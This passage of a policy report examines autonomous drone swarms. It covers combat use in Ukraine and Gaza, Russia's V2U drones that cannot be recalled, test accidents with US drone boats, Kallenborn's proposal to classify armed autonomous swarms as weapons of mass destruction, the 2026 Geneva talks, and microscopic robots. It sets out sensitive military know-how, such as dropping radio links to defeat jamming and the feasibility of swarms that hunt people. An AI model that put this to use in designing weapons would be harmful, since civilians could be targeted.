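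Ukraine's Arms Monitor puts Swarmer's use far higher, at more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That total does not show how many missions involved several drones working together, and it is hard to compare with one unit's hundred or so missions. By September 2025, Swarmer had tested groups of up to 25 drones and said it was preparing a test with more than 100. About six months later, the Economist article still gave 25 as the largest group tested.

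Pasika, a system made by Sine Engineering in Lviv, leaves more decisions to the operator. The drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact, until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud, who has used Pasika in combat, said it had been very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time. His account includes no figures.

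In November 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it was expanding the use of a system for delivering cargo by groups of drones. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) explains that the operator marks an area on a map and the system calculates routes for the whole group. The drones, a fleet in this report's terms, take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies* (2026) repeats the ministry's claim that one of the first units to adopt the system doubled its deliveries in a month. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from the software without knowing the number of deliveries, drones and crews before and after the change.

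### Israel's drones over Gaza

In May 2021, Israel used small groups of quadcopters over southern Gaza to look for rocket launch sites used by Palestinian armed groups. Each quadcopter watched its own patch of land. When one detected a launch, other aircraft or ground units attacked the site. The drone unit's commander said it had flown more than 30 missions with "drone swarms".

The drones shared the search, but they may not have needed to coordinate much with each other. A person could have assigned the patches before take-off, and each drone could have reported to the ground without contacting the others. The Economist, which calls this the first combat drone swarm, says it is unclear how the drones communicated. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, told The Times of Israel that this might not have been the first such attack, but was one of the first that Israel had officially acknowledged.

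According to The Wall Street Journal, the Israeli military does not appear to have discussed swarming since then, and some experts suspect technical problems. Its silence is weak evidence of failure, because armies also keep quiet about technology that works.

### What is known about Russia's V2U

Russia's V2U is a winged attack drone that can reportedly find and choose targets by itself. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published details of it in June 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from Ukrainians, who have examined captured V2Us but are at war with Russia. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) included the caveat "if these reports are true". A week before those details appeared, ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) gave a sceptical assessment of both countries' progress with AI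 drones.

The captured equipment is the strongest evidence. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network. An operator could use this link to fly the drone by hand, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. V2Us intercepted that October and November had a computer able to run image-recognition software but no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have chosen a target for them during the flight.

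The evidence that V2Us work as a group is weaker. Much of it comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash". On 24 May 2025 he reported that seven V2Us had circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk before diving at cars and people in a market. CSIS presents an attack by seven drones that month as a group decision, saying they abandoned a planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians.

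People outside the Russian forces probably can't know what the plan was. The V2Us intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have directed some or all of the seven. Even without an operator, seven identical drones might circle and dive in the same way because each responded to the same scene. A description of their movements isn't enough to establish how they were controlled, though flight logs or software from the drones could be.

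There is even less evidence of progress on other Russian swarm projects. From 2021, the company Kronshtadt promoted a large drone that would direct up to ten small ones and reassign their tasks in flight. CSIS found no evidence that Russia had ever used this system. Since Russia readily tries unfinished systems in combat, CSIS concludes that this one probably never got beyond the concept stage.

### Losing sight of the drone in front

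The V2Us without modems may keep track of one another with cameras. According to the Economist article, each has wings of a different colour, which shows its place in a queue. The red drone might attack the most important target and the orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one in front risks moving ahead of its place in the queue and leading the drones behind it to do the same.

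Suppose red, orange, yellow and green drones are assigned targets 1 to 4, in that order, and smoke hides the orange drone from the yellow one. If the yellow drone's software treats the orange drone as lost, the yellow drone moves up to target 2, which the orange drone is still attacking. The green drone moves up to target 3 in response. Target 2 now has two drones and target 4 has none, although all four drones still work. In a long queue, a mistake near the front could send every drone behind it to the wrong target.

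The yellow drone has misread what it could see. This resembles the problem of Byzantine robots, except that no robot has sent a false message. A short radio message from the orange drone would correct the mistake, but it would also give the enemy a signal to jam.

The account describes a plausible weakness, not a documented accident. CSIS says its reading of the wing markings is an inference it cannot confirm. Beskrestnov mentioned coloured markings on only one of the seven drones over Velykyi Burluk. In Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare*, he said groups of two to six V2Us had been detected several times, which suggested some kind of swarm system on board.

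### Why jamming makes drones harder to recall

Jamming can break the link between a drone and its operator, or block the satellite signals that the drone uses to navigate. One remedy is to keep radio links short, because messages between drones that fly close together are harder to disrupt than messages to a distant operator. Another is to let software on the drone take over some of the operator's decisions.

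The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, can steer itself for the last part of its flight. The operator selects a target, and the software follows it with the drone's camera. If the radio link fails, the drone continues its attack. According to CSIS, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not recognise what it is. The operator's choice of target is therefore the only check on what the drone hits, and nobody can reverse that choice after the link fails.

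Drones in a light show land or return when they lose their link, because flying on would be more dangerous. If an attack drone did the same, an enemy could stop its attack by jamming the link. Tollast notes that it would not be difficult to make drones change route or return when they meet jamming. An army might accept this for reconnaissance or cargo drones that it wants back, but it has reason to avoid it for drones meant to explode.

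Unlike the Molniya, V2Us without modems have no link to jam, so no operator can call them back, even if civilians enter the area after launch or commanders agree a ceasefire. Two of the four ways to stop a group of machines, a broadcast command and a renewable permission, are therefore impossible. Designers could still build in a failsafe, such as a time limit or a boundary set before launch, but it would limit only how long or how far a drone could carry on with a mistake. Otherwise, somebody has to shoot the drone down or wait for it to run out of power. Ukrainian forces have brought down V2Us with interceptor drones.

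Some designs are intermediate. Ukraine's defence ministry says that flying without satellite navigation makes its cargo drones "invulnerable" to jamming, but it also credits secure communications with keeping them on course, and an operator flies each one by hand at the end. The drones therefore still depend on links that could be jammed, although doing so may be difficult. The same links give the operator a chance to turn the drones round.

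### Demonstrations in 2026

In peacetime trials, companies have shown more coordination than anyone has confirmed in combat. Auterion, an American drone software company, has given some of the most detailed demonstrations. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article from August, describes one in which five quadcopters attacked an old British tank on a farm in Maryland. The operator marked five points on a picture of the tank and pressed a button. The drones, carrying chalk instead of explosives, flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another. A person had divided up the targets, so the demonstration showed accurate guidance more than group decision-making.

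In another test, at a National Guard base in Florida, Auterion's drones used live explosives to destroy three inflatable tanks. The US Department of War released video of the test in January. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says that if the group loses a drone, another automatically takes over its target, which would count as group replanning. The company has also controlled two groups of 11 drones at once.

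Meier claims that drones with Auterion's technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said they could not comment. According to the Bloomberg report, those drones acted one at a time, so the figure is not evidence about swarms. The Economist article had said a few months earlier that Auterion's swarm software might already be in use in Ukraine.

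The Florida test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition with 27 chosen participants. In a trial in June, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area as targets, but human commanders rejected them. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota pickups in a desert.

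The trial shows why human approval matters and how a recognition fault could become a common-mode failure. If every drone in a group ran the same software, they could all mistake the same pickups for targets, and comparing results would only confirm the error. A V2U without a modem could not have contacted a person for approval. The official also said that no single company could yet do everything the Pentagon wanted, and that fitting enough computing power on the drones remained difficult.

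Izvestia.kiev.ua, citing The Telegraph, describes a British trial of eight quadcopters in Wales. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets standing in for a column of armoured vehicles. The group carried out a simulated bombing after an operator gave permission. Developers had built the system in four months, and one company involved, Applied Intuition, had made more than 200 test flights. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a single Swedish drone selected and bombed a target by itself, using a map that a person had drawn.

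Announcements of large numbers of drones can be misleading. In 2016, the United States launched more than 100 small drones from three fighter jets and said that they had made collective decisions, but ten years later the groups reported in combat are still far smaller. An American company that once supplied drones for light shows has an order for 4,000 attack drones, according to Shephard's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom*. The company hopes to let one operator manage several at once, but the order is evidence only that the Pentagon wants many drones, not that they can operate as a swarm.

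To judge the makers' claims, outsiders would need to know how many attempts failed, how the drones performed under jamming and which decisions the software made without human help. A video of three direct hits shows none of this. Comparing a coordinated group with the same number of drones flown separately would also help, since coordination may not improve the results.

### Drone boats that stopped and one that did not

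The US Navy's 2025 tests of drone boats show more clearly what goes wrong, partly because journalists obtained internal accounts and video. In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when boats began rejecting instructions and automatically idling. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that the boats became a possible hazard to other vessels and that crews spent the night towing them to shore. The boats ran Lattice, software made by the defence company Anduril. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors gave warnings in a follow-up report.

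Idling is a sensible failsafe for one boat that cannot interpret its orders, but it caused trouble when a whole group idled at once, as it did with the robotaxis in San Francisco.

In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat from another manufacturer hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained video of the collision. A group of machines can stop safely only if those still moving detect the ones that have stopped or receive the stop command themselves.

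A few weeks before the collision, another drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers reached him, and he declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software.

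A later account, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, probably describes the towing accident. In it, an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that switched off a safety lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. The boats now have a physical button to block such accidental commands. They also display their mode more clearly, so a crew towing a boat can see whether it might start moving by itself, which the captain in the water apparently could not.

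## The proposal to treat armed autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Russia's V2U drones have reportedly flown only in small groups. Well before the first one flew, analysts were asking what thousands of machines that choose their own targets could do. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, Zachary Kallenborn (2020) argued that governments should classify some swarms with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He repeated the argument that year in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

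His proposal covers only what he calls armed, fully autonomous drone swarms. By "drone" he means any uncrewed machine on land, at sea, in the air or in space. Drones form a swarm if they work towards a shared objective and change what they do in response to messages from one another. His definition is broader than the strict one because it allows a central controller, but it excludes massed launches.

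"Fully autonomous" means the drones both choose their targets and move by themselves. South Korea has a gun turret on its border with the North that can select targets but cannot move, so its owners know where it will be and who is likely to come near it. Kallenborn imagines a similar turret on the Antarctic ice, where it would threaten hardly anyone. If it had wheels, it might reach a research station.

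### Why two reasons out of three might be enough

There is no agreed definition of a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). Seth Carus, whose review Kallenborn relies on, found 20 definitions within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, so they can't be used to decide whether a new type qualifies. Others are based on the amount of destruction, which would include large conventional bombs and the airliners that terrorists crashed on 11 September 2001.

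Kallenborn asks why people set weapons of mass destruction (WMD) apart from other weapons, and finds three reasons. They can kill very large numbers of people, they kill civilians and soldiers alike, and they kill in unusual ways, through disease, poison or radiation. The first reason applies to any armed swarm that is big enough. The second applies only if the swarm is fully autonomous, because a person who approves each strike can spare civilians. The third doesn't apply to swarms with ordinary weapons, since their bombs and bullets work like any others. He still concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms are WMD and that other swarms are not.

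Kallenborn gives little reason why meeting two of the three conditions should be enough, and landmines seem to be a counterexample. An army can lay any number of mines, and a mine explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier, yet governments regulate mines as conventional weapons. Kallenborn could reply that a mine stays where it is laid, whereas a swarm can search for victims and might kill thousands in a few hours. That difference is real, but it depends on speed and reach, so his argument would have to include them.

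### Does harm grow with the number of drones?

Kallenborn argues that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties because its owner can always add more drones. In the essay for the Modern War Institute, he notes that the technology company Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 2,018 in 2018. He writes that if all 2,018 had carried bombs, they could certainly have caused mass casualties.

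Intel's light shows are a poor guide to how drones would perform in combat. Kallenborn himself says in a note to his study that the preprogrammed drones at the 2018 Olympics were not a true swarm. Forming a picture over a stadium is also far easier than attacking a defended city. Even without enemy fire, the Melbourne show lost 427 drones to the wind.

More drones do more harm only if enough of them get through. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety in the United States, writes that 75 per cent of some types of drone made today never reach their targets. At that rate, an attacker would have to build, launch and coordinate 4,000 drones to get 1,000 through, and the defenders could add to their defences in the meantime. Kallenborn accepts that swarms are less lethal than traditional WMD and that there are far more defences against swarms. He cites a count of 537 products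 for stopping airborne drones.

The premise also applies to weapons that are not autonomous, since an army can enlarge an attack by launching more drones, shells or missiles. Kallenborn answers that the need for human control limits the size of such an attack. If an operator needed 30 seconds to check each target, one person would take more than eight hours to check 1,000 targets, while 50 people would take ten minutes. An army could hire 50 operators, but this would cancel part of the saving from using cheap drones, and a swarm of 100,000 would require thousands of operators.

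Attacks on buildings avoid this problem because planners can choose the targets days in advance. Autonomy helps most when the targets are people, because they move. The first premise is therefore strongest for swarms that hunt people and much weaker as a general claim about large numbers of drones.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

In the essay, Kallenborn calls these swarms "inherently" unable to distinguish military from civilian targets. The study limits the claim to the near term and the foreseeable future.

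A drone would first have to recognise whether somebody is carrying, for example, a rifle or a rake, perhaps in rain or shadow. It would then have to interpret the situation, because a man with a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier in uniform may be too badly wounded to fight, in which case the law protects him. The task is easier at sea because warships look different from cargo ships and have fewer things to hide behind.

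Kallenborn describes how two roboticists disagree about whether machines will ever manage this. Noel Sharkey expected in 2012 that they might achieve limited discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within 50 years. Ronald Arkin thinks robots could eventually do better than soldiers, because a robot is expendable and so can hold its fire when unsure, and because it doesn't shoot out of fear or anger. Kallenborn replies that lacking emotion helps only if the robot's judgement is already close to a person's. He also doubts that armies would treat valuable robots as expendable, though this objection is less convincing for cheap drones that explode on impact.

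Even a swarm with accurate software can kill many civilians if it is used where civilians far outnumber soldiers. Suppose a swarm searches a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them soldiers, and its software classifies 99 per cent of soldiers and 99 per cent of civilians correctly. It would pick out 99 soldiers and 99 civilians, so half the people it attacked would be civilians. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about ten civilians would be among the targets. In an area with no civilians, the same software would endanger none. Kallenborn also says that the outcome depends partly on where commanders choose to use a swarm.

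Better recognition would therefore undo his second premise, and he accepts that it might. A software update could then turn a WMD into a conventional weapon, and so could a setting that required human approval. Governments would have an incentive to claim that their software was good enough, and outsiders would find that claim very hard to check.

Some objections to autonomous weapons don't depend on how well the weapons work. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that people should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). This objection applies even to a drone that never makes a mistake.

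### "Slaughterbots" and the argument about it

Much of the public debate began with "Slaughterbots", a short film that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, showed at a UN meeting on conventional weapons in 2017. In the film, swarms of tiny drones recognise faces and kill activists and politicians, and a manufacturer boasts that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from new technology, released the film online, where it had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Russell said afterwards that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". Kallenborn opens his study with the film and asks whether Russell was right.

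Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, criticised the film in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that December. He thought it made four doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones to kill civilians, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep such weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise an attack on that scale. Russell and three colleagues disputed his article in the same magazine a month later and defended a treaty as a way to stop these weapons before companies began mass-producing them.

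Ukraine's wartime output has since supported Russell's view that small attack drones can be mass-produced. But Ukraine built its drones to fight an army, and people still fly most of them. Scharre's point about motive still holds, because no government is known to have built swarms for massacring civilians.

The evidence on defences gives each side some support. Nets, jamming and interceptor drones stop many attacks in Ukraine, as Scharre would have expected, but armies have to keep improving these defences because jamming doesn't stop drones that steer themselves. Scharre also thought the film exaggerated the threat, and specialists still complain that people overstate the technology. Robert Tollast, for example, recently expressed doubts about swarms in Ukraine.

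### How people might misuse such swarms

The main danger shown in the film is mass killing, and Kallenborn agrees that swarms could be highly effective at it, especially against unprotected people. Infantry spread over open ground would be vulnerable, and crowds of civilians even more so.

Kallenborn also warns that a government could use swarms for genocide, because signs of ethnicity are often visible and software might detect them. Better recognition that would let a drone spare civilians could also let it select them by appearance. A swarm could then stop being indiscriminate, and so fall outside his definition of a WMD, while becoming more useful for genocide.

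He is more doubtful about using swarms for assassination, which the film shows in detail. A large swarm is noisy and easy to see, so the target may have time to escape, and any drone that falls may reveal who sent it. A single drone would usually suit an assassin better. He makes exceptions for governments that kill opponents at home and for terrorists who want attention.

When Kallenborn wrote, no terrorist group was known to have built a true swarm, but the Islamic State had carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul. He mentions chemical and nuclear plants as possible targets because damage there could harm people over a wide area. Six years later, the UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could find them increasingly easy to get (Anews, *Why is the world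 struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

The Modern War Institute essay also mentions a risk to nuclear forces at sea. Countries put nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy that can't find the submarines can't destroy them in a surprise attack. If underwater swarms could find and follow the submarines, these countries might fear losing their ability to retaliate, which could push them to use the missiles early in a crisis. Kallenborn does not say how close anyone is to building such swarms.

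Swarms could also make a war spread by accident. Kallenborn describes how a fault could cause a swarm to stray into a country outside the conflict, kill people there and bring that country into the war. Scharre has warned of a "flash war" between opposing autonomous systems, by analogy with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices plunge within minutes. Suppose one swarm mistakes a movement for an attack and fires, and each side's software takes two seconds to respond to the other's last move. In the six minutes that one OFFSET commander had to wait before recalling falling drones, the two swarms could make a total of 180 moves. No such incident between swarms is publicly known.

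### Could somebody build one now?

In his July 2026 article, Choussat argues that a drone weapon for mass killing needs no scientific breakthrough. Small aircraft, software for navigating around buildings and software for tracking people all exist, and he thinks someone only has to combine them cheaply. If such weapons do not already exist, he writes, the reason is more ethics and other military priorities than engineering.

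His strongest point is that killing civilians indiscriminately requires none of the skills that autonomous drones still lack. On a battlefield, a drone has to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, and armies still rely on human pilots for this. Poor recognition makes autonomous swarms unattractive to a careful army, but it would do little to hinder an army that wanted to massacre civilians, so slow progress at the front is less reassuring than it looks.

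But as with the smart-lamp worm, showing that each part works does not show that they would all work together. Thousands of cheap drones would have to survive delivery, wind, defences and their own faults in a crowded city. Choussat describes such an attack as a scenario and offers no test or simulation. The American defence official who said it was hard to fit enough computing power on drones was talking about machines that choose their targets more carefully, so that remark only partly answers him.

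Choussat is also pessimistic about defending cities. Nets and energy weapons can protect particular places, but defenders have to install them beforehand, and buildings block both their view and their weapons. He expects swarms to appeal mostly to weaker states that want to deter stronger ones without nuclear weapons. But Kallenborn argued in 2020 that swarms would make poor deterrents, because a deterrent has to be reliable and an enemy with many possible defences may not believe the threat. The disagreement depends on how well cities can defend themselves, and no attack of this kind has happened that could settle it.

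### What the war in Ukraine adds

Kallenborn had almost no evidence from combat when he wrote. His best example was an attack on Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 by 13 home-made drones, or ten according to his essay. Russia said it had stopped them all without injuries, while the group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an air-defence launcher. Kallenborn could not confirm either account.

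Far more evidence is now available from Ukraine, where Choussat attributes 80 per cent of casualties to drone strikes. If that is even roughly right, cheap drones in large numbers can do enormous harm, as the first premise requires. But he also says that human pilots fly most of the small drones responsible, usually leaving only the last part of the attack to software. The casualties therefore provide little evidence of what autonomy or coordination would add.

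The V2U attack on cars and people in a market at Velykyi Burluk would support the second premise if the drones chose those targets themselves, but this is unproven. The trial in which American drones proposed parked pickups as targets is firmer evidence of poor target recognition.

Nothing publicly known since 2022 comes close to the swarm in the film. According to a November 2026 Los Angeles Times report, activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in some conflict zones but not widely deployed.

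### What the label would change

The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty forbid countries to place WMD on the ocean floor or in space, and neither defines the term. If governments accepted Kallenborn's proposal, both treaties would cover armed autonomous swarms. But they would not restrict swarms on a battlefield or over a city, where the dangers he describes are greatest. Restricting swarms there would take a new treaty.

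UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. Kallenborn suggests extending it to ready-made autonomous swarms and the software behind them. This might be the most useful change, because he expects only countries with advanced militaries to build sophisticated swarms in the near term. But it would be hard to enforce, because factories make drones for many peaceful purposes and anyone can copy software.

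The label might also affect decisions to go to war. In a 2012 Washington Post poll, 17 per cent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, but 63 per cent would have supported it if Syria's government used chemical weapons on its own people. Kallenborn thinks the prospect of intervention could discourage governments from using swarms against civilians. The poll asked about chemical weapons, though, which people have feared for a century, and a new label for drones may not produce the same reaction. Kallenborn wants governments to debate which swarm attacks would justify intervention. He suggests that 10,000 drones sent against civilians might, while two sent against a military base in an existing war probably would not.

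To draw such lines, he proposes a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the size of their weapons. Without one, a swarm with a single armed drone would technically qualify as a WMD. Autonomy is harder to check than the number of weapons, because full autonomy exists mainly in software. Inspectors could examine crashed drones, as Ukrainians did with V2Us, but they would learn how autonomous a swarm was only after somebody had used it.

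### Rules on autonomy instead

Most campaigners want rules based on what a weapon does without human control, whatever its size. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, calls for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrict the others.

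A few imaginary cases show where the two approaches part.

| Weapon | Kallenborn's proposal | The ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One autonomous drone that attacks people | Not a WMD, because it is not a swarm | Banned |
| 10,000 armed drones, with a person approving every target | Not a WMD | Not autonomous, so the existing law of war applies |
| 10,000 autonomous drones that hunt people | A WMD | Banned |
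| An autonomous swarm that attacks only warships | Unclear, because warships are easier to recognise | Restricted, or banned if unpredictable |

Rules on autonomy cover weapons that armies already use in small numbers, and they need no casualty threshold. They also avoid the problem that better recognition poses for Kallenborn's proposal, since a ban on targeting people would apply however accurate the software was. But they depend on deciding how much human involvement counts as control. A person who approves 1,000 targets in ten minutes is technically involved in every strike but has only about half a second to consider each target.

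Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. But Anews explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. This uncertainty makes it harder to take precautions and to hold anyone responsible.

### The talks in Geneva

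Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 2025). This meant working out what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among these states, just over half of all its parties. The experts adopted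 their report by consensus on 4 September, their chair told a UN preparatory meeting.

The convention's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. The proposal failed in talks that ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, and the parties instead gave themselves two more years to work out an agreement. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said they would decide at the end of that period whether it should be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

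Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, although Ukrainian forces use increasingly autonomous drones.

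A month earlier, in October, an even larger group of 163 states had supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiating an agreement. The committee decides by majority vote, but it cannot make a treaty binding on anyone. Under the convention, a single party could have blocked negotiations despite those 163 supporters.

Reactions to the agreement were mixed. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* records that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called for states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The result missed that deadline by at least two years. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible, according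 to Anews. Max Tegmark, one of Russell's co-authors in the dispute with Scharre, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for a 14th year.

Countries that want binding rules sooner could write a treaty outside the convention, where no single state could veto it. This is how the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines was made. Neither Russia nor the United States joined that treaty, and the countries best able to build large swarms might also stay out of a similar one on autonomous weapons.

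## Microscopic robots that exist today

The smallest robots that researchers have built are much smaller than the drones in "Slaughterbots" and can do far less. Some are chips that move slowly through a dish of liquid. Others are magnetic particles, clusters of living frog cells or folded strands of DNA. Most depend on people for light, a magnetic field or building material, so people can often stop them by taking it away, although collecting them afterwards is much harder.

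News reports use "microrobot" and "nanorobot" loosely, although the largest of these machines are thousands of times longer than the smallest. A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre.

| Machine | Approximate size | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Kilobot, for comparison | 33 millimetres | A battery and vibrating motors |
| Smartlet | 1 millimetre | Light |
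| Xenobot | Under 1 millimetre | Living frog cells |
| Penn and Michigan robot | 340 micrometres | Light |
| Particle in a magnetic swarm | 200 to 400 nanometres | A magnetic field from outside |
| DNA nanorobot | Tens of nanometres | Contact with particular molecules |

### A computer smaller than a grain of salt

In December 2025, the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced what they call the world's smallest fully programmable, autonomous robots, which they had described in *Science Robotics*. Each robot is a silicon chip measuring 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres, with solar cells, a temperature sensor, a processor and memory. Lassiter, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* that its volume is one ten-thousandth that of the smallest earlier digitally programmable robot.

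The robot swims without moving parts. Its electrodes pass a current through the surrounding liquid. The current moves charged atoms, which drag the liquid along and carry the robot with it. According to Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025), the solar cells produce 75 nanowatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of what a smartwatch uses. Swimming takes about 60 nanowatts.

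The memory holds 32 instructions and 16 small numbers, less than 500 bits in total, about as much as 60 letters of text. To fit a useful program into it, the designers made single instructions carry out whole tasks. One measures the temperature to within about 0.2°C, and another drives the electrodes for a set number of cycles.

In one test, Lassiter and colleagues programmed a robot to look for warmth. It compared each temperature reading with the one before. If the liquid had cooled, the robot swam in an arc to explore, and if the liquid had warmed, it turned on the spot. When the researchers reversed the warm and cool sides of the dish, the robot set off in the opposite direction without anyone steering it.

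The robot moves at 3 to 5 micrometres a second, so it takes one to two minutes to travel its own length. A full turn takes 20 minutes to an hour.

The price of a penny per robot in the announcement is a forecast for mass production. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that the robots they made cost less than $1 each, but their own figures suggest more. They give a price of around $10,000 per square millimetre for about 100 chips, each with over 100 robots. A hundred robots take up at least 7 square millimetres on each chip, so 100 chips with 10,000 robots would cost about $70,000, or $7 per robot.

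### Programming and stopping them with light

A blue lamp powers the robots, and a green lamp sends them instructions as flashes. A robot ignores the flashes until it detects an opening sequence called a passcode, and then it stores the instructions that follow in its memory. The passcode keeps flickering light from changing the program by accident. One passcode works on every robot, and another works only on robots of a particular type.

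An operator could use the common passcode to broadcast a stop command, much as operators do with the transmitter above the Kilobots. The passcode protects against accidents but not against intruders, since anyone who knew it and had a suitable lamp could presumably reprogram all the robots in a dish.

Turning off the blue lamp is simpler. The robots need at least 200 watts of light per square metre to compute and swim. Strong sunlight provides about six times as much, so switching off the lamp might not stop a robot that had escaped outdoors, though it would move too slowly to get far. Salty liquids such as blood would slow it further, because the electric field that drives it is weaker in liquids that conduct electricity well.

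### Have they worked as a group?

Penn Engineering says the robots can travel in coordinated groups "much like a school of fish", at up to one body length a second. That describes the simpler robots in *Electrokinetic Propulsion for Electronically Integrated Microscopic Robots* (Hanson, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2024), which had solar cells and electrodes but no processor. A camera tracked the robots, and a computer calculated where each should go and aimed a separate pattern of light at it. A robot turned when one of its two motors received more light than the other. The computer used this to arrange the robots into lines and triangles and to make a chain of them follow a leader. The robots could not have held a formation without the computer controlling them.

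The robots with processors have done less together. Lassiter and colleagues gave two of them different instructions, and each followed its own, but the robots cannot communicate with one another. They can report a temperature by wiggling in a coded pattern, which the researchers read through a microscope.

Campbell, Skelil and colleagues (2026) have since developed a faster way to report, described in *Scalable reflective communication for microscopic electronics*. A small electrical signal changes how much light a coated patch on a chip reflects, and a camera might be able to read many chips at once. One patch kept switching for more than 31 hours, although its signal had weakened by about 90 per cent by the end. In the demonstration, the chips measured temperature and sent their signals to an outside observer.

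Larger robots are more advanced. Chemnitz University of Technology's *Smart Microrobots Learn to Communicate and Collaborate in Water* describes "smartlets", millimetre-sized robots that exchange light signals with their neighbours. *Modular electronic microrobots with on board sensor-program steered locomotion* (2025) calls its microrobots' ability to sense and steer for themselves a step towards collectives, which suggests that large self-organising groups are still some way off.

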